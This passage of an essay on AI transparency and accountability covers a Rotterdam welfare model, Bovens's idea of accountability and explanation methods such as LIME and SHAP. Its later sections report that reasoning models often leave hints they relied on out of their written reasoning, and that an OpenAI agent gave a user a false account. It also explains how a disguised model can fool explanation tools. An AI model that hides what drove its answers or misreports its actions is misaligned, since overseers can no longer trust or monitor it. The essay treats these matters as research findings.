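Some of the same researchers have since divided transparency in other ways. Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz (2023), in *Three Levels of AI Transparency*, distinguish transparency about the algorithm, about the user's interaction with it and about its place in society. Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, stress "vertical transparency", or disclosure to oversight bodies. They consider it essential for understanding the combined risks of systems such as social media recommenders,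 where each user sees only a small part of what the system does. An inspector of the pricing shop would need it for the same reason.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology examined how much explanations could achieve in a real system, the Rotterdam model that journalists had found to be biased. The city used the model to select welfare recipients for re-examination, and in 2019 it led to 22% of fraud investigations. It used 315 facts about each person, including missed appointments and personal relationships.

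Buszydlik and colleagues used a method from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures to control a whole process. They used public documents to map who influenced the re-examinations, from the consultants who interviewed recipients to the team that handled complaints. They then looked for points where someone might fail to act, act at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time, or do something unsafe. They identified five hazards and considered whether explanations could reduce each one, assuming the explanations were accurate and meaningful.

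| Hazard | How it could arise | Could explanations reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model uses biased or unsuitable facts about recipients | Not enough, because experts must judge which facts are acceptable |
| Misunderstood results | Staff can't see why the model selected someone, so they can't correct it | Yes, partly |
| Lack of notice | The city doesn't tell recipients that a model selected them | No, because the city has to inform them first |
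| Late complaints | Recipients depend on their benefits and find a model's choice hard to dispute | Yes, partly, by suggesting what they could do to change the result |
| Repeated selection | The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | No, because staff must step in or change the model |

Explanations could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards, and even those would be difficult to reduce. The model used 315 facts about each person, so an official looking for groups that it treated unfairly would have 49,455 pairs of facts to consider, before any combination of three or more. When the researchers used a well-known method to generate counterfactual explanations, some of the explanations involved changing up to 70 facts about a person. An interpretable model would not have solved the problem, because hardly anyone could follow a formula with 315 inputs.

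The result does not show that explanations fail three times out of five, because Buszydlik and colleagues chose the hazards themselves, studied one city and could not interview its staff. They accept that other researchers might reach slightly different conclusions. But some of their reasoning doesn't depend on the count. Even a perfect explanation method is useless to a woman who doesn't know that a model selected her, because she has to be told this before she can ask for reasons.

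Rotterdam also shows the value of wider transparency. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. They used the code, the training data and the model to show that the model was inaccurate and prone to discrimination. The city had tools for measuring bias, but according to Buszydlik and colleagues its staff never actively used them. Even so, disclosure would not have removed every hazard, because the city could have published everything and still investigated the same innocent people again and again.

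### Whose interests prevail

Larsson and Heintz say that interests must be balanced, but not which should prevail when they conflict. The shop wants to protect its model, Maria wants to know why she paid more, and other customers want to keep their purchases private. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, describe a power struggle over transparency in which each side can use the word for its own purposes. Citizens invoke it to demand public scrutiny. Companies invoke transparent markets while resisting regulation, and developers use the ideal of open technology to speed up new products. If nobody has decided how much each interest should count, the balance may favour whoever has the most influence.

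A broad concept is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the shop has handed over its sales records, but it is much less clear how to check whether customers are literate enough or the wording is fair. Aula and Erkkilä argue that broad accounts of AI as a mixture of technology and society often expose problems without giving anyone a way to hold an organisation accountable. Companies may not fill this gap voluntarily. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* reports that leaders of organisations that build AI rarely made transparency a priority, partly because they felt little pressure to comply with legislation. Apart from information on bias in data, the builders shared little about a system's design or its wider effects.

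The best reply to both objections is to give different people different access. Larsson and colleagues discuss a proposal by de Laat that oversight bodies should see everything while the public sees less. Inspectors would have to keep what they learn confidential. The shop could then cite its trade secret to avoid publishing the model, but not to hide it from an inspector. The inspector would also have a specific duty to enforce, which is easier than enforcing "transparency" in general.

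This reply is convincing about access but leaves some problems unsolved. Somebody must still decide how much Maria should learn, and it would be reasonable to make the shop justify anything it withholds from her. A theory of transparency cannot settle whether a €3 gap between districts is fair. Inspectors also need time and expertise. Larsson and colleagues noted that the European Union's draft AI Act provided for only between one and 25 extra full-time staff in each member state, which other scholars called "dangerously optimistic".

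### Larsson and Heintz compared with Kroll

Larsson and Heintz agree with Kroll that publishing code or explaining individual outputs is not enough. They differ from Kroll more on what organisations should disclose and how others can check it.

| | Larsson and Heintz | Kroll |
|---|---|---|
| What to disclose | How the system works in its setting, including where its data come from, how users understand it and how it affects groups | The system's purpose, requirements, design choices, tests and effects |
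| To whom | Users, affected people and supervisors, according to their needs and competing interests | Mainly those who oversee the organisation, though some proofs could be open to anyone |
| How to check it | Supervisory authorities examine systems, using methods that they still have to develop | Overseers use reproducible decisions, protected records and cryptographic commitments |

Kroll's records would show why the shop bought income scores, who approved them and whether anyone tested their effect on different districts. The six matters don't include these reasons. In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish transparency about how a system works from an account of why someone considered it good enough. Larsson and Heintz pay more attention to customers like Maria, who can't ask for a record of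 a pricing model they don't know exists.

Kroll's approach is better for checking, because cryptographic commitments would let an inspector confirm that the shop set its prices with the model it had submitted. They would not show that Northside customers paid €3 more on average, so the inspector would also need the sales records.

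## The case for accountability as answering to others

Some researchers think an organisation is accountable when it owes an answer to someone who can act if the answer is bad, because information alone does not oblige anyone to do anything. For example, an inspector may find that an online shop charges one district €3 more. Her finding will change the price only if the shop has to explain the difference to her and she can act if the explanation is a bad one.

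Most accounts of accountability as answering to others start from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and wanted a definition narrow enough to check. In the resulting definition, which Henriksen and colleagues borrowed, an actor must answer a forum's questions and may face consequences for its conduct. Publishing documents doesn't meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consulting people before a decision doesn't meet it either, because they can't judge conduct that hasn't happened yet.

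For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but parliament may take up their findings and put pressure on a minister. Bad publicity can also be a consequence.

In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) reviewed 242 articles published from 2008 to 2018 and applied Bovens's definition of accountability to algorithms. She concluded that the account has to cover a system's whole life and is spread across many actors and forums. The developer of a welfare model might answer to the city that bought it, the city to its council and the courts, and a caseworker to a manager.

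### One wrongful decision

Suppose Sara earns €1,300 a month and receives housing benefit, which her city pays to people with incomes up to €1,800. Her brother lends her €2,400 for a new boiler. The city uses a model that estimates income from bank deposits. The model counts the loan as wages, spreads it over three months and puts her income at €2,100. A caseworker accepts the figure and stops her benefit.

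| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | Sara appeals to a tribunal, and the city answers for the decision | The city says the software company is responsible, or Sara doesn't know she can appeal |
| Duty to answer | The city must reply by a deadline | The city may reply if it wishes, and doesn't |
| Explanation and justification | The city says that it counted the €2,400 as wages, and why it uses deposits to measure income | The city says only that her income was too high |
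| Questions | The tribunal asks whether anyone checked where the money came from | The company claims a trade secret, or nobody on the tribunal knows what to ask |
| Judgement | The tribunal finds that a loan is not income | The benefit rules don't define income, so the tribunal accepts the model's figure |
| Consequences | The city repays Sara and corrects the model | The city repays Sara and leaves the model as it is |

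The failure in the last row is easy to miss, because Sara has won. If the model made the same mistake about 200 people and ten of them appealed, the tribunal could help only those ten. The other 190 would need a forum that reviews the city's decisions as a whole, such as an audit office.

Answering to several forums creates what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum applies different standards, so the city could satisfy its council by reporting the money the model had saved and still treat Sara unlawfully. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites a similar finding that the World Bank answers well to the governments that authorise it and badly to the people its decisions affect. The bank's defenders and critics can both appeal to "accountability" because they mean answering to different people.

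A Dutch case shows that much can depend on which forum acts and when. From 2015, the Dutch state and local governments used a system called SyRI to pick out welfare recipients for fraud investigation, only in neighbourhoods with high levels of problems such as poverty and unemployment. After years of public controversy, a court overturned the legislation behind it, partly because the system lacked transparency and accountability. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* concludes that political scrutiny before a system goes into use is vital but fragile, and that if it fails, other forums struggle to compensate afterwards. Scrutiny before use fits awkwardly with Bovens's view that accountability concerns past conduct. But Bovens also notes that a parliament can make ministers justify their positions before they attend a meeting in Brussels. A council could similarly demand a justification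 before its city buys a model.

### Four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account, and identified four barriers: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates the argument for machine learning. It starts from the premise that people deserve blame for a harm when they caused it by acting wrongly. Each barrier makes it harder to identify those people or lets them avoid answering for the harm.

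Many people contributed to Sara's loss. One team chose deposits as a measure of income, another trained the model, the city bought it and a caseworker relied on it. According to Cooper and colleagues, machine learning makes this problem of many hands worse because developers often build on other companies' general-purpose models, which are also the work of many people. They still think tracing a harm back through these stages is a solvable technical problem.

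A forum does not always have to work out who did what before it holds someone responsible. Bovens describes four ways to deal with the problem of many hands: responsibility can fall on the organisation, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. The last is the fairest way to punish people, but it needs detailed evidence of the kind Kroll's design records would supply. A tribunal that only wants to restore Sara's benefit can hold the city responsible and leave the city to work out which employee or supplier was at fault.

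Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating software errors, or "bugs", as inevitable. With better tools, a bug that was once unavoidable can become a result of carelessness, but machine learning has made the excuse more believable, since a statistical model will always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that is 94% accurate at detecting skin cancer. Its developers can say that any missed cancer falls within the expected 6%. That may be true, but people still need to justify the decision that 94% was good enough and any decision not to arrange a further check for the patients the model might miss.

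People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Developers who use machine learning can make a similar excuse by blaming chance. The order of a tumour-detection model's training examples can affect how well it performs, so its developers may call a missed tumour bad luck, even though they chose the training method and could have tested how much the order mattered. Companies can also scapegoat the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

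Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", the title of a 2017 paper by Kroll and colleagues, because only people and organisations can be accountable. This is a fair complaint about the title, but the paper itself puts the burden of proof on organisations. Cooper and colleagues' more serious objection is that the phrase reduces accountability to procedure, although Kroll and colleagues concede that applying a rule consistently does not make it just.

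The fourth barrier, ownership without liability, arises when companies claim strong rights over their software and data while their terms of service deny responsibility for harm. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms, under which whoever was best placed to prevent the harm pays for it, even if nobody can prove fault. Sara would not have to find out which of the many people involved made the mistake. But strict liability would not make anyone explain the mistake, and a company might find it cheaper to pay the few people who claim than to repair the model. Strict liability therefore works better as a supplement to a forum that can demand reasons than as a replacement for one.

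None of the barriers is permanent. Researchers could have dismissed discrimination by models as another inevitable error, but many developed methods to reduce it, and people now expect developers to deal with it.

### Accountability as a practice

Bovens's definition works best where both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, considers cases where they don't. A president who refuses to explain an action to the public is defying accountability, and it would be odd to think the refusal removed the obligation. Johnson therefore describes accountability as a social practice that exists to limit power. People demand explanations, question them and impose sanctions, which can create an obligation that few had recognised before.

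Johnson thinks even an evasive reply can help, because a company that answers complaints about pollution with a report on its charitable giving has still accepted that it should report to the public. This argument seems too hopeful on its own, since a company could publish such reports for years without cleaning anything up. The argument is more plausible when the public's demands come with a threat, and Johnson notes that industries often adopt standards to avoid regulation.

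Johnson thinks algorithms mostly lack agreed norms. When a bridge collapses because a beam failed, investigators ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the engineer specified the wrong size, the builder installed it wrongly or the operator allowed too much weight. They can judge each answer because each job has a standard. Johnson found no comparable public standards for choosing a model's data, deciding when it is accurate enough or deciding whether to use one. The European Union's AI Act has since given separate duties to the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organisations that use them, so the gap is smaller than it was in 2022. Rules are still needed for details such as whether Sara's city should have checked deposits before treating them as wages.

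Accountability cannot supply the principles by which conduct is judged. Lechterman argues that it mainly serves to verify compliance with principles people have already agreed on, although it can expose gross wrongdoing even when they disagree. This limits the whole approach, because a tribunal with ample powers could still uphold an unjust benefit rule indefinitely.

A forum also needs people who are willing and able to examine what they receive. In *Transparent to Whom?* (2018), Kemper and Kolkman argue that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. If Sara's city published its model and nobody with the necessary skill looked at it, the mistake about loans would remain. Bovens complicates this claim with the example of school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK, who put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed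 findings, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to answer for their schools in public. Apparently, the possibility that people will read a report can influence conduct before anyone reads it. But the inspectors had already examined the schools and parents could understand the results, so a city that publishes a model no one has inspected has less reason to fear public scrutiny.

### Whether explanation can weaken accountability

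In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can direct blame away from the people who design a system. People judge others partly by their reasons, and blame them more if they seem to have acted intentionally or to have been able to do better. A system that gives reasons may appear to have intentions and abilities. Studies have found that people blame AI systems for harmful decisions, and that in bail cases they blame them about as much as they blame human judges.

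Blame can also fall on the person affected, because a counterfactual explanation seems to give people some control over the result. Sara's letter might say that she would have kept her benefit if she had not received the €2,400. That would be true of the model, but it would make accepting her brother's loan sound like the mistake. Lima and colleagues add that designers choose which explanations people receive, so a company could choose ones to play down its own part.

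Lima and colleagues infer this effect from research on blame, intention and trust. The bail studies show that people blame machines, but not that they blame them more when the machines' decisions come with explanations. An experiment could test this by describing the same wrongful decision with and without an explanation and asking people who was at fault. Without such evidence, the shift in blame is a plausible risk of unknown size.

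It is compatible with Baum and colleagues' argument that a person who decides with a system's advice needs an explanation to be responsible for the result, though the two seem to conflict. Baum and colleagues are concerned with what the decision-maker knows, and Lima and colleagues with whom other people blame. If Sara's caseworker had seen that a single deposit had pushed her over the limit, he could have asked about it, and he would deserve more blame for stopping her benefit without asking, but Sara might still blame the computer. Lima and colleagues accept that responsible use of these systems requires explanations. They want organisations to prefer interpretable models, test explanations on the people who will receive them, and accept duties that the law assigns in advance.

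The wording of the city's letter therefore matters a great deal. If the city writes "The system estimated your income at €2,100", it names nobody who could answer for the figure. It could instead write that it counted a €2,400 deposit as wages, that a named official approved the decision, and that the tribunal can overturn it. This would explain the model equally well and also tell Sara who has to answer to her.

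### Questions that each role can get answered

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, have turned the question "transparent to whom?" into a formal test. They describe a role, such as job candidate or appeals assessor, as

$$R = \langle Q_R, S_R, V_R \rangle$$

where $Q_R$ is the set of questions that a person in the role needs answered in order to use their rights or do their duty, $S_R$ is what they know about how the process works, and $V_R$ is what they can see of actual cases, for example in logs. A system is transparent to the role only if $S_R$ is enough to answer all the questions about the process and $V_R$ is enough to answer all those about cases.

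They applied the test to a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool, after more than ten hours of interviews with its staff and the tool's provider. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The table gives some of the results for the existing process and two ways of using the tool.

| Role and question | Existing process | Tool replaces the first scoring by staff | Tool alone decides who goes on to an interview |
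|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Partly | Partly for those who go on, no for the rest |
| HR manager: which steps use personal data, and can I trace it? | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Yes, by asking others | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: do the records show that staff followed the procedure? | No | Partly | Partly |

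Which questions the tool leaves unanswered depends on how the municipality uses it, so certifying the tool alone would not show whether the hiring process was transparent. The last row also shows that AI does not always make matters worse, since the tool at least keeps scores, while staff had been choosing candidates in meetings without recording their reasons.

Brännström and colleagues describe an appeal by a candidate who gave hostile answers to two questions and scored zero on them, then answered 16 others well and still got low marks. The assessor can see that something is wrong but can't find out why. Human evaluators scored a minority of candidates, and nothing in the results showed which ones. After the assessment, the provider had to disclose this, and the municipality began to record its informal decisions.

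These are the researchers' own judgements about a tool that the municipality had not yet adopted, and one of them co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment. Their method is still useful, because a forum can use it to work out which records to demand before a dispute begins. But it doesn't establish which questions people are entitled to ask, and someone who is able to answer a question may still have no obligation to do so.

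### The power to change a decision

The other three approaches would each give Sara or her tribunal something useful. An explanation would reveal the €2,100 estimate. Kroll's proofs and design records would show whether the city treated everyone alike and who chose deposits as a measure of income. The wider transparency that Larsson and Heintz favour would show her that a model was involved and let an inspector look for other people in her position. Supporters of all three expect somebody to use this information, and some want regulators to do so.

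Accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone to whom the city must answer. Before Sara's city uses the model, it should be able to name a body outside the department that she can turn to. That body needs the right to question the city and its supplier, enough expertise to understand their answers, and the power to have her benefit restored. Someone must also be able to make the city correct the model for the people who never appeal.

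## Do explanations describe what the model does?

A tribunal that asks why Sara lost her housing benefit may receive an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a language model. The tribunal can rely on the explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the model's output. Some explanations describe the causes incorrectly. The tribunal may also receive several conflicting explanations, with no obvious way to choose between them, or one that the city picked or manipulated to protect itself. Better methods could reduce incorrect descriptions, but they wouldn't stop a city from choosing the explanation it likes best.

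### Explanations that misreport the model

Some of the clearest early evidence that explanations can misreport what a model does came from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model. People often judged these maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared them with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the model. The outlines looked strikingly like some of the maps.

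Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. That network could memorise its training pictures but would do no better than chance on new ones. A faithful map should look very different for a normally trained network than for one altered in either way. If a map of a medical scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the network linked scans to diagnoses.

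Two methods, simple gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test, because their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, so someone who only looked at the map could easily have missed the breakdown.

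A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the test results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed the tests on images made to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label. When an image contains a single object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it, so the original tests may have been unfair to some methods. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can change whenever the model changes and still highlight the wrong things, and nobody has a set of correct maps to compare it with.

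SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, has a different weakness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether an input's share shows what would happen if that input changed. People often assume that it does. For example, researchers in a study of cancer trials, cited in the paper, took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's overall result.

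Suppose, for example, a lender scores applicants only on how many credit cards they have, and equal numbers of applicants have one, two and three cards.

| Cards | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

An applicant with two cards scores 40 under either model, ten points below average, so SHAP gives her cards a share of −10 in both cases. To raise her score, she should get a third card under model A but give one up under model B. The share is correct, but she can't tell from it which to do.

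Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any method that is complete and linear. "Complete" means that the shares add up to the gap between the output and the average output. "Linear" means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each input's share depends on its own effect alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses an input's share to judge whether raising the input would raise the score. Let specificity be her lowest chance of being right among models where it would, and sensitivity her lowest chance of being right among models where it wouldn't. Then

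$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gives one half for each, so the shares alone can't guarantee anything better than guessing. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting how the model treats people far from her. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near her and give her the same share. The result applies to models flexible enough for this construction, which include most neural networks but not linear models.

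A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained and tested ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. To find the true answer for a given input, they changed the input slightly and ran the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but no method did on the images.

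The researchers' check also suggests a remedy, which is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can never change by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$, within a distance $\delta$ of the original value, with a probability of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

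With $L = 1$, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% effect from changing one input by up to 5%. Checking ten inputs together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs for a similar result. The method therefore takes little computation to test one fact in a person's file, but a lot for a broad search.

### Explanations that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. They paid little attention to differences in the exact numbers, which each method calculates in its own way. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy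 count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measurements. The simplest takes the $k$ most important inputs in explanations $A$ and $B$ and calculates the fraction they share:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

A simple way to measure whether two explanation methods agree is to count the facts that both rank among the most important. Stricter versions also require those facts to be in the same order or to push the prediction in the same direction. The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about US defendants to predict their risk scores. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were a number of defendants for whom the facts one method ranked high were facts the other tended to rank low. The pairs agreed more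 on the simple measure, but any two lists of five facts out of seven share at least three, so a high score on it is weak evidence that the methods agree.

The methods disagreed more about text, where every word is an input. In most comparisons, two methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on how the researchers divided the image. LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate single pixels, produced almost unrelated rankings.

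In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky, because a faulty model should produce odd explanations, and people who discard them may miss the fault. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% had no principled approach, which is 12 of these 14 people.

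Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the explanations is wrong. In the earlier loan example, the refusal had several correct explanations because each answered a different question. Some disagreement is also unavoidable when inputs overlap. Suppose income and rent carry nearly the same information about applicants. One accurate model may rely mostly on income and another, just as accurate, mostly on rent. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and rent first for the other. A stable ranking would be the same for both models, and a complete ranking would have to put one input ahead of the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can meet all three conditions.

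The best compromise in that paper averages the results from many models. This gives a steadier ranking, but a lender uses one particular model to refuse an applicant, and the average may not describe that model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare data scientists some confusion, but it wouldn't make the explanations faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

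### Explanations that the organisation controls

An organisation with something to hide may try to stop others from understanding its model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how it could do so.

The altered copies of a person's data that LIME and SHAP rely on often look unlike real data. An applicant might become a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. An organisation can train a second program to recognise the copies, then use a biased rule $f$ for real people and a harmless rule $\psi$ for everything else:

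$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real person's data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Volkswagen's engineers used the same trick in the emissions scandal.

Slack and colleagues built models that made decisions based only on race or gender, then disguised them in this way. The table shows how often the disguise kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanation when the harmless rule used a single input. The last column shows how often the model disguised against SHAP still made the same decision as the original biased rule.

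| Dataset | Hidden basis for decisions | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions preserved (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 US defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Hiding a model's bias from LIME changed none of the decisions the organisation wanted to make, but hiding it from SHAP was harder and changed between 9% and 25% of them. A model disguised against LIME also failed to mislead SHAP, so inspectors gain some protection by keeping their choice of method secret. Researchers have since worked on defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025).

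*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that an organisation doesn't need to cheat, because it can choose among many legitimate explanations. Defences against disguised models would not prevent this. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. Having many explanations helps the developer, who can look at all of them, but it also lets the bank give the customer whichever is hardest to challenge.

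A bank can have many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant in a standard set of German loan data. The bank can also choose which group to compare an applicant with. In one simple example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of with her own group shifted almost all the importance assigned to one input to another, even though the model stayed the same.

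Even the choice of model gives the bank some control over its explanations. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On the loan data, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals for a typical applicant also worked for another type of model. A regulator could limit this control by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group in advance. But the bank would still choose the model, and an examiner would find it hard to argue that one accurate model was more appropriate than another.

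Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model herself. Even to check that the explanations have anything to do with the model, she needs to run it on cases of her choice, and if she can do that, she can compare approval rates for men and women directly. This argument is convincing for an examiner looking for discrimination, but it is less helpful to Sara, who can't run the city's model and wants to know about one decision.

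They also claim that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision. Leonelli similarly objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. Both points are persuasive when an explanation divides credit among inputs, because there are many reasonable ways to divide it. But some statements about a model are true or false. For example, the tribunal could order the city to remove the €2,400 deposit from Sara's file and run the model again. If the estimate of her income fell from €2,100 to €1,300, the deposit made the difference, whatever other explanations the city gave.

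### What language models write about their reasoning

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences. Many recent models write a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps are output from the same calculation as the answer, though they look like a record of how the model reached it. Developers train a model to produce likely text and good answers, and it can do both without accurately describing its own calculation. The written steps can influence the answer, because the model processes them before it continues, but anything in the prompt can also influence it, whether or not the steps mention it.

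Researchers can't easily compare a model's written steps with its actual calculation, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. Researchers can also change the steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer without half of its reasoning, that half probably didn't matter much.

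*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The hints were artificial, but an applicant's name or nationality could affect a recommendation in the same way without appearing in the written reasons.

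*Lie to Me* cites a more encouraging study, which found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length. That study used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Another study cited there found that models can appear faithful but leave out important factors, which makes them hard to monitor, and that this varied sharply between model families. According to a third, the text a model writes while thinking may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in models that anyone can download.

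The models in the 2025 hint tests are now well behind the best ones, so the 25% and 39% may not apply to a system an office might buy today. Newer models may be better or worse, but one of OpenAI's agents gave its user a false account in 2026, which shows that the problem has not gone away.

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. The evaluation organisation METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in the sense these tests measure. A model that needs many steps to solve a problem has to write some of them down, so a reader can check them. A caseworker could spot that a model added up Sara's deposits incorrectly. But the caseworker couldn't conclude that her nationality had no influence just because the steps don't mention it.

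### What happens inside the model

Anyone with access to a model's internal calculations can study them directly instead of relying on its written output. A neural network contains units called neurons, each of which responds to certain patterns and sends a signal to later parts of the network. Researchers long believed that many neurons responded to unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To separate the concepts, researchers trained additional models such as sparse autoencoders. As with LIME, the problem is that the additional model only approximates the original.

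Several studies in 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions of a model's calculations in terms of neurons can be as compact as those based on sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames much of the confusion about neurons on the design of an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements that left its size and training data unchanged. Cammarata also estimates, as a working hypothesis, that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job if positive and negative signals are counted separately.

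In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that responds to questions about both a password-cracking tool and the Bible. In both cases it adds the word "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer, so it does not mix concepts as its activations alone would suggest. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

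These findings make neurons more promising as evidence, but they don't yet explain a decision. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a company paper that accompanies Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, for each word or word fragment, made one large model's predictions only slightly worse. Even so, a file of 1,000 word fragments would leave 320,000 neuron signals to examine in every layer.

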